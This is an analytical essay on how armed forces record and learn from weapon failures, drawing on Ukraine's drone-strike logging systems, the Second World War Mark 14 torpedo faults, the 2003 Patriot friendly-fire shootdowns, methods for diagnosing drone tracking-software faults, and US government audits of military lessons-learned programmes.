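Ukraine records its drone war mainly in Delta, a battle-management system that combines reports, sensor data and drone video in one digital map. Commanders and many soldiers can open it on a phone or tablet. Troops add more than eight million objects to the map each month, and Delta carries over 75,000 video streams a day, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. A platform called Avengers automatically detects enemy vehicles and other objects in the streams.

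Mission Control, which the ministry launched inside Delta at the end of January 2026, logs drone flights. It replaced two reports, forms 5.31 and 5.32, which could take a busy unit several hours to fill in and send, according to the ministry's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*. Crews entered more than 1.8 million mission results in September 2026, up from about 196,000 a month at the start of the year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026). By 1 October the log contained nearly 3.6 million reconnaissance missions, more than 3 million strike missions and almost 500,000 interceptions of aerial targets, as well as logistics and mine-laying flights.

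A separate store of about five million combat images is meant for training AI models. The ministry opened it to Ukrainian arms manufacturers in August 2026 through a platform called Avengers Labs (*Українські оборонні компанії отримали 5 млн фото з поля бою*). Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that in September the ministry also agreed to admit up to 12 British companies. Companies train their models inside the platform and cannot take the images away.

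The points scheme, officially the Army of Drones Bonus or ePoints, rewards units for confirmed hits with points they can spend on drones and other equipment in a government online marketplace. Each claim needs at least two videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), which describes one from the attacking drone and another from a surveillance drone that filmed the body. A government innovation fund then verifies the result (Ministry of Defence, *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes*). Nearly 95 percent of units that operate drones have joined, the ministry says in *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment were supplied*. Ukrainian forces recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026).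 The monthly total rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June.

### What the records leave out

A member of the checking team told the BBC in *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* that the points scheme has two categories, "hit" and "destroyed". A miss earns nothing, so a crew has no reason to submit the video. Some software errors would count as successes. If the software's lock slips from the truck the pilot chose to another Russian truck beside it, two videos will show a destroyed truck, the unit will get its points, and the checkers will have no reason to ask which truck the pilot meant. This would be a near miss, an error that could have caused harm but did not, because the second truck might have been an ambulance.

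People label frames in the image store so that models can learn to recognise Russian equipment. In its account of the labelling rules, CSIS mentions resolution, season and technical data about the footage. Recording that a drone's software picked the wrong object in a frame would be a separate task. The Avengers team tests models for false alarms on a separate set of images, which include camouflaged tanks and tanks hidden in bushes. These tests can reveal a weak recognition model before anyone uses it in combat, but still images cannot reveal a tracker that drifts over several seconds.

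CSIS reported that the software ranks live video streams by how much is happening in them and gives low priority to reconnaissance flights over fairly empty fields. The ranking helps overworked analysts find the enemy, but it also makes them less likely to be watching when a drone wanders off and crashes in such a field.

Mission Control comes closest to a record of failures. In February 2026 the deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said the ministry could see every effective mission, "but we also want to see all ineffective missions" (Ukrinform, *Mission Control system records more than 2,800 strikes per day*). The ministry now says that crews log every combat mission and the system shows which Ukrainian equipment is lost, how far from the front line and in what circumstances (*Mission Control data*).

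Several hundred thousand strike missions a month probably end without a confirmed hit, which suggests how many failures the log may contain. Strike missions made up about 35 percent of everything logged by 1 October. If that share held in September, crews recorded some 620,000 strike missions that month, while the points scheme confirmed about 200,000 hits in June. The comparison is rough because the months differ, the June total includes Russian drones shot down, and crews may not claim every hit.

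Myronenko told Livingstone that commanders can see which drones are effective, and this could expose a performance failure if crews record the right details. Suppose a brigade flies 1,000 drones of one type, and 200 of them have a faulty version of the guidance software. The good drones hit half the time and the faulty ones a fifth of the time. A commander who sees only the drone type gets a hit rate of 44 percent, which bad weather could easily explain. A commander who also sees the software version gets 50 percent for one version and 20 percent for the other. Public descriptions of Mission Control mention the type of drone but not the software version. If the system does not record the version, commanders could miss a fault in one module that is spread thinly across several types of drone.

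Hit rates would not reveal a rare safety failure, because a single strike on the wrong person would hardly change them. For the failure to be noticed, someone would have to report the strike as something other than a miss.

### Why crews might not report a failure

Points have already changed how Ukrainian crews fight. In autumn 2025 officials doubled the points for killing or seriously wounding a soldier. The ministry credited the change with measurable results, though Russia's growing use of small infantry groups also contributed. If points affect which targets crews choose, they may also affect what crews write down.

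Entries in Mission Control feed into the points ranking automatically, and commanders can use them to see which crews are effective. A review of more than 300 Air Force interceptor-drone crews found that over half had shot down no Russian strike drones in 2026, according to Delo.ua's *Понад половина перевірених екіпажів дронів-перехоплювачів не збили жодної цілі у 2026 році*. The review is good evidence that Ukraine's records can expose poor performance, but it also gives crews a reason to describe their failures carefully or leave them out.

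A crew could probably misreport the cause of a failure more easily than hide the failure, since the unit will eventually notice that a drone is missing from its stock. Jamming is the obvious explanation because it is common, is nobody's fault, and leaves little evidence to check. Hits have to be confirmed on video, but there seems to be no similar check on the reasons crews give for misses.

Fear of punishment may matter even more after a strike on civilians or friendly troops. There is little public evidence about how this affects Ukrainian drone crews, but a crew that lost its video and suspects it hit the wrong people has a clear reason not to report it, since doing so would invite an investigation. The crew might also not know whom it hit. Some reporting systems protect people who come forward because of this fear, but there is no public sign that Mission Control does.

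Tired crews probably leave out smaller events. Abolishing forms that took hours should lead crews to report more flights, but a quick digital entry is poorly suited to describing odd behaviour, such as a target lock that jumped for half a second and then recovered. A crew preparing its next launch may not bother to describe it.

Crews want drones that work, and manufacturers want to sell them, so a pilot with a faulty module has good reason to complain to its manufacturer. ZIR, which makes an autonomy kit, told CSIS that it continuously collects reports of problems from new pilots. These complaints may reach engineers faster than an official report would, but other units using the same module may never hear about them.

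Secrecy limits who can study the failures that crews do report. Germany is set to become the first NATO country to use Delta, but it will not get access to Ukraine's combat data (Mukhina, 2026, *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*). Ukraine has good reason to withhold the data, since a list of the conditions in which its drones fail would be very useful to Russia. It does allow some partners to train AI on its data. In May 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, described this as a trade in which Ukraine gets faster development of autonomous systems (The Insider, 2026, *General AI*). The terms he described concerned training new models, and he did not mention sharing failure reports.

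People wrongly hit by a drone often cannot report it to the side that launched it and could correct its software. A family in Russian-held territory has no safe way to complain to a Ukrainian brigade, and Ukrainian investigators cannot visit the site. Russian officials may publicise the strike, but they have reasons to exaggerate it and seldom provide evidence about the software. The contested zone along the front is now 18 to 24 miles wide, according to The Washington Post, and hardly anyone can safely collect wreckage there.

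### After-action reviews in drone units

Very little public evidence shows how Ukrainian drone units review their own flights. The ministry says that personnel analyse "what worked, what did not, and why" and adjust their tactics for the next mission. It gives no example of a review and does not say who takes part or how often units hold reviews. The statement appears on a page promoting Mission Control, so it is better evidence of what the ministry wants than of what units do.

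Jajcay kept statistics and could say why most of his team's sorties had failed, but he does not describe any regular review of them with the team's commanders. He writes that commanders sometimes insisted on flights even when enemy jammers were almost certainly operating in the target area. The commanders had not acted on a lesson the team had already identified. His account covers one unit in 2024 and 2025, before Mission Control existed, and other units may have done much better.

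The ministry's wording also concerns tactics, which a unit can change for itself, and does not mention faults in the software.

### Is this the best-recorded war so far?

"We clearly record every single hit," President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in January 2026, and the war in Ukraine has arguably left more evidence than any earlier war. Nobody filmed most of the shells that missed in earlier wars. Now a pilot's camera often films the approach and a second drone films the result, so a single strike can leave more evidence than a whole day of shelling once did. If the army keeps the video, engineers who discover a fault in October could search the summer's footage for flights where the same thing happened, without relying on anyone to have reported it.

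That case is strong for piloted drones and for hits, but weaker for failures, because Ukraine has organised its checking around success. The points team examines thousands of hits a day, and there is no public sign of a comparable team for misses. It is also unclear how much video from failed flights the army keeps. These gaps could be closed fairly cheaply, since the cameras and the database already exist. A team that reviewed even a small random sample of failed AI-guided flights would learn things that hit counts can't show, though it would still learn nothing from a drone that lost its link a kilometre from the target with no other drone watching.

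## Telling a weapon fault from operator error or enemy action

A crew's report of a miss does not establish the cause, which may be a fault in the weapon, the way the crew used it, or something the enemy did. Each explanation calls for a different remedy and reflects badly on a different organisation. In the Second World War the US Navy took 21 months to explain the failures of its main submarine torpedo. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot missiles shot down a second friendly aircraft before anyone had fully explained the first incident.

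### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the standard torpedo of American submarines when the war with Japan began in December 1941. It was meant to explode in one of two ways: a magnetic device would set it off beneath a ship's keel, where the blast does the most damage, or a firing pin would set it off if it hit the hull. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance had developed it at Newport, Rhode Island, with very little live firing, partly because each torpedo cost about $10,000. Clay Blair's *Silent Victory* (1975) is a standard history of the submarine war that followed.

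American submarine crews complained about their torpedoes within weeks of the United States entering the Second World War. On its first war patrol, the Sargo fired 13 torpedoes and sank nothing, although its captain, Tyrell Jacobs, had tracked some of the targets long and carefully. Jacobs broke radio silence to question the weapon. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance blamed the crews' aim and maintenance. This was plausible, because the crews were new to war and some of them did miss. Torpedoes that missed sank, so nobody could examine them for faults.

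Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines in Western Australia, used a fishing net to test the complaint that Mark 14 torpedoes ran too deep. On 20 June 1942 a submarine fired a torpedo, set to run at 10 feet, through the net from 850 yards. It made a hole 25 feet down. Two more shots the next day ran 8 and 11 feet too deep. The bureau objected that the crew had not balanced the torpedoes properly, so Lockwood repeated the test in July and got much the same result. Under pressure from Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, the bureau ran its own trials and on 1 August accepted that the Mark 14 ran about 10 feet too deep.

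Newport had tested the torpedo with practice heads that were lighter than real warheads. The torpedo's depth mechanism also measured water pressure on the tapering tail, where the flow lowered the pressure, so it registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo down.

Once crews corrected the depth, many torpedoes began to explode before they reached the target. Deep-running torpedoes had mostly passed too far below the hull for the magnetic device to react. The device often reacted too early nearer the surface, partly because a ship's magnetic field has a different shape near the equator than in the northern waters where Newport had developed the device.

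Torpedoes that exploded early were easy to mistake for hits. In April 1943 the submarine Tunny fired ten torpedoes at Japanese aircraft carriers from about 880 yards, and the crew heard seven explosions. Intelligence later indicated that all seven had been premature. On 24 June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to disconnect the magnetic device in their torpedoes. Submarines under Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped develop the device, kept using it for months.

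The firing pin was the remaining problem. On 24 July 1943 Dan Daspit, captain of the Tinosa, stopped a Japanese whaling factory ship of 19,000 tons. With no escort in sight, he moved to 875 yards, square to the hull, and fired nine torpedoes one after another. He watched through the periscope as all nine hit without exploding. He took his last torpedo back to base, where technicians found nothing wrong with it.

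At the end of August, Lockwood, who now commanded all the submarines at Pearl Harbor, had live torpedoes fired at underwater cliffs on the Hawaiian island of Kahoolawe until one failed. Divers recovered it and its firing pin was found to have moved but struck too weakly to set off the charge. Technicians then dropped warheads, without their main explosive, from 90 feet onto a steel plate. About seven in ten failed when they landed squarely, and fewer failed when the plate was at an angle. A square hit stopped the torpedo so abruptly that friction held back the pin. Lighter pins fixed the problem, and submarines began carrying them around the end of September.

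The drop test also counted against the bureau's explanation that poor shooting had caused the failures. If that were right, the best-aimed shots should have failed least, but perfect right-angled hits were the most likely to be duds.

Each fault had hidden the next, because a torpedo has to reach the target before its exploder can fail. Suppose, in an invented example, that crews fire 100 well-aimed torpedoes and 80 run too deep. Half of the other 20 explode early, and seven of the remaining ten are duds, so only three work. Correcting the depth raises the number that work to 15, also disconnecting the magnetic device raises it to 30, and adding the new pin raises it to 100. The bureau could be slow to accept a second fault because, even with the depth corrected, 85 of the 100 torpedoes would still fail, and anyone who expected a single cause might well go back to blaming the crews.

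### The Patriot and the Tornado

The Patriot is an American air-defence missile system. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its computer sorts them into types, and operators see the results as symbols on a screen. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s missile shield designed for nuclear war. He thought this mode unsuitable for crowded skies, where a computer handles ambiguous cases poorly.

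Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had the job of stopping ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the crews had no role against aircraft but could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an automatic request for identification and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

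The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors identified by the RAF's board of inquiry. The Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. Had this crew waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as the Tornado's path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the two identification systems in use. The Tornado's own transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

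US Central Command, which ran the war, summarised the same event differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that its officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

The British and American investigators had shared their evidence, so they disagreed mainly about which fact to call the cause. That choice determined who had to change something. The RAF could make sure that a dead transponder triggered a cockpit warning, as its commander recommended. Only the Americans could narrow the Patriot's criteria, and blaming the transponder alone gave them no reason to.

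### The second shootdown

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which let people check each target again. This slowed the weapon down but did not reveal why it had mistaken an aircraft for a missile.

On 2 April a battery near Karbala reported an Iraqi missile. The battalion's command centre accepted the report, and a second battery detected the same threat and concluded that it was being targeted. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that this agreement made everyone "increasingly confident". Two Patriot missiles then destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

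According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch. But according to Hawley, a battalion officer told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. If Hawley is right, the precaution adopted after the Tornado accident helped to cause the second one, because it meant that an order to get ready led to a launch.

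Accounts also differ on what the radars detected. Central Command concluded that operators had mistaken the aircraft for a missile but did not explain how. Hawley wrote that radar interference had produced a track of a nonexistent missile, and that the Patriot interceptor, searching for it with its own seeker, found the F/A-18. The MIT professor Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggested how such a track could arise. When two similar radars illuminate one aircraft, the first may pick up the second's pulse as well as its own. If that pulse arrives a tenth of a millisecond late, the first radar registers an object some 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft, and at some heights and distances this false target appears to move like a ballistic missile.

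Postol offered this as a guess, but under either his explanation or Hawley's, a second battery's agreement should have reassured the crews less. Two batteries with the same radar and software, perhaps interfering with each other, can easily make the same mistake, so they can't check each other as well as independent observers can.

Recordings of the radar data might have settled the matter. Riggs, a journalist who had been embedded with the battalion, found in his television report *Blue On Blue* (2004) that none of its electronic data recorders were working, and that soldiers had often complained about breakdowns and a shortage of spares. Some of his sources were anonymous. The Defense Science Board did not mention the recorders, but it also wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents.

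### What the Army knew between the two

The Army had repeated warnings that the Patriot misidentified objects. A 1996 Pentagon report described "very high" levels of fratricide in tests in the early 1990s, and the problem recurred in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, according to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study of how the Army designed the system around its operators, found that knowledge of these errors had not reached operator training or tactics. In the 1991 Gulf War, stray signals from American equipment produced false targets, and technicians ended the problem with software changes and makeshift shrouds on the backs of the radars, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*.

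More evidence appeared in the months and days before the Tornado was shot down. A battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an unsigned information paper from the U.S. Army's air-defence school, records that Patriot sites across the theatre did not share their anomalies with one another. In Kuwait, Riggs watched an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into a command post shouting at the crew not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly brought down a Navy F/A-18. About 12 hours before the Tornado was hit, a battery automatically fired at a target that did not exist. Riggs found a log entry, quoted in *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), that reads "Missile fired before they could override".

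A day or two after the Tornado incident, a Patriot battery locked its radar on an American F-16, whose pilot fired first and hit the battery's radar. The crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Central Command called the two incidents "separate and distinct" but was considering changes to procedure, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. That description was partly fair, since the Tornado's transponder wasn't working and the F-16 incident could be blamed on an absent operator. But in both cases a Patriot had classified a friendly aircraft as hostile, and a staff that filed the incidents separately could miss that.

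Some of this experience reached people who could use it. White mentioned in an email home that he was steering clear of Patriot batteries. On the night he died, another battery was ordered to fire at the other F/A-18 in the pair, but its officers held back to look at the flight data, according to Riggs's sources. That battery was farther from the front and had more time. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they launched nothing more in that phase of the war. This was the most effective remedy of the campaign, and it worked without anyone having to establish what had caused the shootdowns. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The restriction had left the Patriot almost useless against them, since they arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission.

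The full inquiries took far longer. The British findings appeared after nearly 14 months, and Central Command's summary of the F/A-18 inquiry appeared after 20. Within about four months, however, the Center for Army Lessons Learned had circulated a briefing that listed poor aircraft identification as a known weakness.

### Crew, software or both

The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, there were nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 friendly flights. If the computer mistook one in 10,000 friendly flights for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms, and nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screens would be friendly aircraft. An error rate that looks excellent in a test can therefore be dangerous when enemy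 missiles are rare.

In the Patriot case, it is hard to divide the blame between the crew and the machine. The operators could have checked whether the object was flying at a missile's speed, but Hawley described a culture in which good performance meant "trusting the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry was harsher, and called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to so limited a standard. Ding (2024) argues more generally that the way armed forces develop such systems sets their users up to fail. If the training and the display made an operator's mistake likely, other operators will repeat it, so an investigation should not end at "human error".

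The U.S. Army later installed satellite radios to connect battalions with higher headquarters and improved the software that classifies objects, according to its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests.

### Why the same miss has several possible causes

In the earlier example of a drone losing a truck under some trees, a jammer may have cut the link before the lock was complete, the pilot may have locked on to the wrong part of the picture, the camera image may have blurred, or the tracking software may have followed a shadow.

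Crews that blame jamming will usually be right. Suppose that in 100 flights jamming causes 30 misses and slipped locks cause five, and that the video cuts out early in nine-tenths of the jamming losses and half of the slips. About 30 misses will then have missing video, and jamming will have caused 27 of them. A crew that writes "jamming" beside all of them will be right more than nine times in ten but will misfile every slipped lock in the group. The error is harmless for the crew, which needs to know about jammers, but it is serious for engineers trying to find software faults.

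One cause of drone failure can also hide another, as happened with the Mark 14. Heavy jamming brings down many drones before their tracking software takes over, which hides faults in the software. If an army fits better radios, more drones will reach the tracking stage and more will lose their lock on the target, even though the software is the same. Commanders could easily conclude that the latest update had made tracking worse.

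Several causes can also act together. Losing the video to a jammer would have been harmless if the lock had held, and the pilot could have corrected the slipped lock if the video had still worked. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) separates the causes of AI incidents into the system's development, the conditions it was working in, and the error it made. The paper covers software agents that browse the web or write code, but the division suits drones. In this case, training footage with too few trees is a development cause, the trees and the jammer are conditions, and following the shadow is the error. An investigator who records all three gives the manufacturer, the electronic warfare officer and the pilot something each can change.

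### What a learned model lacks

Investigators of the Tornado case could read the rule that caused the misclassification and see that it was too broad. Engineers could likewise trace a fatal Patriot failure in 1991 to the way its software kept time. A neural network has no such rule to read, because its behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical weights that training adjusts together. No single weight makes it mistake a puddle for a vehicle. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that failures of AI weapons can be hard to detect because people may be unable to audit the basis of a model's decisions with much confidence.

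Engineers can find the conditions under which a model fails without knowing how it works internally, just as Lockwood's crews proved that torpedoes ran too deep without knowing anything about water pressure on the tail. An engineer can feed the model pictures and change one thing at a time, such as brightening the shadow under the trees, removing a branch or replacing the truck with a car, to see which change keeps the tracking box on the target. This gives a practical diagnosis, such as "loses dark vehicles when more than half the vehicle is in shade", but it does not identify a line of code to correct. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on more pictures of that kind, which also changes how it behaves on all the others.

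To diagnose a failure, an engineer needs to know which version of the model the drone was running, as well as having the footage. By the time the engineer examines the failure, the unit may have installed a newer model. If the new model tracks the target correctly, that doesn't prove that the old one was at fault or that the update fixed it. The engineer has to run both versions on the same footage. If the old one fails and the new one succeeds, the update has probably helped. If both fail, the fault is still present in the newer model. If both succeed, the cause was probably something other than the model, or the test did not reproduce the flight accurately. The comparison is possible only if someone has kept the old version and knows which drones carried it.

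### The records and tests that would settle it

| Possible cause | Record needed | Test | Who is likely to hold the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Signal strength over time, and the hours when friendly jammers were on | Check whether the drone went off course before or after the link failed | The crew and electronic warfare units |
| Pilot | Control inputs, the position of the cursor and the moment of handover | Check what the pilot locked on to, and whether the pilot took back control | The crew, if its ground equipment saves them |
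| Camera | Original frames, before radio transmission | Run the same software on a clear picture of the same scene | Nobody, if the drone explodes |
| Model or tracking software | Version, settings, and the position and score of the tracking box in each frame | Replay the frames through the same version, then change one thing at a time | The manufacturer has the software; the drone usually has the log |

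Ezell and colleagues give a similar list for software agents: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. They want developers and operators to retain these and hand them to investigators on request.

Replaying a drone's recorded video through its software has limits. The crew's recording has passed through a radio link, which adds noise and drops frames, so the model in the laboratory gets a worse picture than the model on the drone did and may lose a lock that held in flight. Software that ran too slowly on the drone's processor may keep up easily on a workstation. The recorded pictures also depend on how the drone steered. If the replayed software turns left where the original turned right, the next recorded frame no longer matches its course. An exact replay is therefore valid only up to the first point where the two differ,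 which is often the most informative moment. After that, engineers need a simulator or a real flight.

One clip is seldom enough to identify a weapon fault. If a fault makes the lock slip in one approach out of 20 under trees, an engineer who replays 20 such approaches has about a 36 percent chance of seeing no slip. The engineer would need to replay about 60 to bring that chance below 5 percent. A single crew might need months to collect that many, but a brigade or a ministry could find them quickly if it had kept the footage of misses and marked which ones had trees.

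Sending tracking data to the pilot during the flight would add little to the load of live video. If the module sent the position of its tracking box, its score and a version number at 20 bytes a frame, 30 times a second, it would add about 600 bytes a second. Manufacturers may object that the enemy could intercept the data, which is a reason to encrypt it.

No single organisation holds everything in the table. As with the Bureau of Ordnance, the party with the technical knowledge also has the most to lose from finding a fault in its own product. A manufacturer that relies on repeat orders may be keener than a wartime bureau to satisfy its users, but it is under more pressure to blame the pilot. An independent investigator would need the right to access the logs and the old versions, which is one of the issues in the reporting systems proposed to the US Congress in 2026.

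Units can test for software faults themselves. Lockwood had to use up scarce torpedoes on his tests, but autonomy modules are cheap and a drone without a warhead can often fly again. A brigade that suspects its modules lose vehicles under trees can park a truck at the edge of a wood behind its own lines and fly 60 approaches at it. The drones would come back with their logs, and a pilot with a working link could stop any that chose the wrong target. The trial would not reproduce Russian jamming or a driver trying to escape, but it would show whether the software fails without enemy action, which a crew can almost never tell from a single miss.

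## How well militaries pass lessons on and keep them

A brigade that has flown a guidance module at a parked truck 60 times may know exactly when the module fails, but every other brigade using it still has to learn this. The best public evidence on how well armed forces pass on such knowledge comes from the United States, where auditors working for Congress have examined military lessons-learned programmes since the 1980s. They have repeatedly found that the services record lessons but do not make sure that anyone uses them.

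### The 1993 audit

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, audits the government for Congress. For *Army Training* (1993), its staff spent a year examining whether the Army corrected the weaknesses that units showed at combat training centres, where they fight mock battles while instruments and observers record what happens. The auditors read regulations, action plans and trend reports, and interviewed officials at CALL and several Army schools that write training and doctrine, as well as commanders in two divisions.

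Units kept losing track of the battle, coordinating reconnaissance badly and planning their communications poorly. Fratricide is the clearest case, because the auditors could date each step. In August 1988 an M1 tank on a firing range in Germany shot several rounds outside its permitted area, hit two infantry fighting vehicles and caused several casualties. The general in charge of Army training ordered CALL to study the problem at the National Training Center in California. Weapons there fire lasers instead of shells, so the instruments recorded each time a unit "destroyed" a vehicle on its own side.

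In February 1989 the Army issued a plan to correct six weaknesses, including target identification and fire control, and assigned the work to particular organisations. Those organisations either did not do the work or kept no record of it, and CALL went on finding the same problems through 1990. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Army issued a new plan in December 1990, weeks before the Gulf War began. It covered the same six areas and two more, and this time the Army followed up on it.

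The Army had therefore identified the problem, planned a fix and assigned people to carry it out nearly two years before the Gulf War. Friendly fire caused about a quarter of American combat deaths in that war. GAO did not show that the 1989 plan would have prevented any of them, and better training might not have removed some of the causes, such as night sights that let gunners see vehicles too far away to identify. But fratricide problems became less common in training after the Army acted on its 1990 plan, so the 1989 plan would probably have helped too.

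GAO gave two reasons for the failure. Nobody ranked the lessons by importance, so each of the Army's 18 schools chose which ones to work on, and nobody tracked what the schools then did, although an Army regulation required it. A general told the auditors that the Army's leaders knew about the recurring problems from conferences and meetings and that this informal approach worked well, but the auditors replied that the problems kept recurring.

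Army officials pointed out that some mistakes will always recur, because new soldiers keep arriving and have to learn. An army has to teach every new tank crew to identify targets, but it has to correct a recognition model only once, as long as nobody later installs a version without the correction. GAO's record of repeated human mistakes may therefore understate how well lessons-learned systems would distribute a software fix, though it is a fairer guide to whether they would get anyone to make the fix.

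GAO recommended that the Army rank the problems and hold the schools accountable for solving them. The Department of Defense agreed and promised new guidance.

### The 1995 audit

Two years later, GAO's *Military Training* (1995) extended the inquiry to all four services and the Joint Staff. The auditors checked whether each organisation collected its important lessons, analysed them for trends, distributed them, and confirmed that the corrections had worked. They read database entries, followed up a sample of corrective actions, and asked units whether they used the lessons. In the report's subtitle, they described the potential of this material as "largely untapped".

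Many lessons never reached the databases. Marine Corps officials estimated that they received less than half of the after-action reports due from units after major exercises. One Air Force command collected five lessons from all its units' exercises and operations in 1991. One of its wings had recorded in its own database that radar systems identified friendly aircraft as hostile and disrupted a strike mission. The wing did not know that it was supposed to send its lessons to the command, or even that the command had a lessons programme.

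Only the Army looked for trends. The Navy left a report out of its database if it resembled one already there, so nobody could use the database to see which problems recurred. A similar rule would make a shared software fault in drones much harder to detect, because it would discard the repeated reports analysts need to tell a fault in the drone from one pilot's bad luck.

These gaps caused repeated problems in later operations. The services had trouble sending one another air tasking orders, which coordinate aircraft from different services on a mission, during the Gulf War and again in Haiti in 1994. An Air Force report on the intervention in Somalia found that earlier exercises and operations had already documented almost every problem there, and concluded that "we end up paying again to achieve the same undesirable results."

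The audit also reports that the Army analysed friendly-fire incidents at the National Training Center from 1990 to 1993 and acted on the results, and incidents there fell by more than half. This is the only figure in either audit that measures whether a mistake became rarer, and it comes from a place where instruments record shots that hit the shooter's own side. The Army could not have counted slipped locks this way unless somebody had logged them.

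GAO made eight recommendations and later closed all of them as implemented, but its notes on each one show that "implemented" could mean very little. The Joint Staff said it lacked the resources for any trend analysis, and the Navy was considering using reservists for it because it could not pay for analysts. The Defense Department had adopted many of the recommended rules, but that does not show that units have stopped repeating the old mistakes.

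### Later audits

A later GAO audit, *Operational Contract Support* (2015), found that staff rarely used JLLIS, the joint lessons database, to share what they had learned about managing contractors in war zones. The database had no label for the subject, which made those lessons hard to find. The Joint Staff made a modest improvement by adding a label and a shared area for contractor lessons.

GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2018) is the audit closest to the problem of drone software, because it concerns a single aircraft, the F-35, that three services fly. The Marine Corps recorded its F-35 lessons on its own website, and its officials relied on personal contacts and phone calls to share them with the Air Force and the Navy. The Defense Department agreed with GAO's recommendation that the F-35 programme share lessons formally, and planned a database for 2020. In the summer of 2022 its officials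 were still arguing about who had the authority to do it, and GAO kept the recommendation open.

After a fire wrecked the USS Bonhomme Richard in San Diego in 2020, GAO found that the Navy had also lost some of the lessons it collected from ship fires because it did not share them consistently, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Needs Better Systems To Share Fire Risk Lessons Learned*.

The most recent of these audits, GAO's *Ukraine* (2025), covers the American training of Ukrainian soldiers, mainly in Germany, between February 2022 and April 2024. US commands are supposed to enter their observations in JLLIS within 45 days of an event. The Army group that ran the training in Germany entered nothing in the first three months of 2024. Of more than 30 Army organisations involved in the training, about half submitted observations in the seven months to April. Many of the people the requirement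 applied to had never been told about it. The auditors reviewed 26 of the documents that governed the training, and only three mentioned the importance of using JLLIS.

Another organisation held its observations back until it had validated them. That is reasonable for doctrine but too slow for a dangerous drone fault.

By May 2025 the US command in Europe had rewritten its instructions to require use of the database, and GAO closed that recommendation.

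These audits probably understate how much soldiers learn from one another. GAO mostly checks whether organisations follow their own procedures, and soldiers may share lessons through frequent calls and visits even when they neglect the official database. The US Army added more trench warfare and drones to its large exercises as a result of training Ukrainians. But phone calls help only people who know whom to ring, and a drone crew seldom knows which other units have the same module.

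### Why lessons decay

Staff turnover is the simplest reason militaries lose lessons. In April 1988 the head of the Army's training command approved a list of 28 priority problems, and officials intended to plan solutions to the most important ones, but nobody carried the plan out. When GAO's auditors asked why, they found that everyone involved had left the command and nobody had kept records. Officials at the Engineer School needed several days to find a copy of another 1988 plan that they were responsible for carrying out.

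The training of Ukrainians had the same problem 35 years later. A new American task force took over in Germany every nine months, and each one rewrote the method for assessing the training. GAO found that this made the data hard to combine over time. If it took a year of reports to recognise a drone fault, those reports would span at least one handover.

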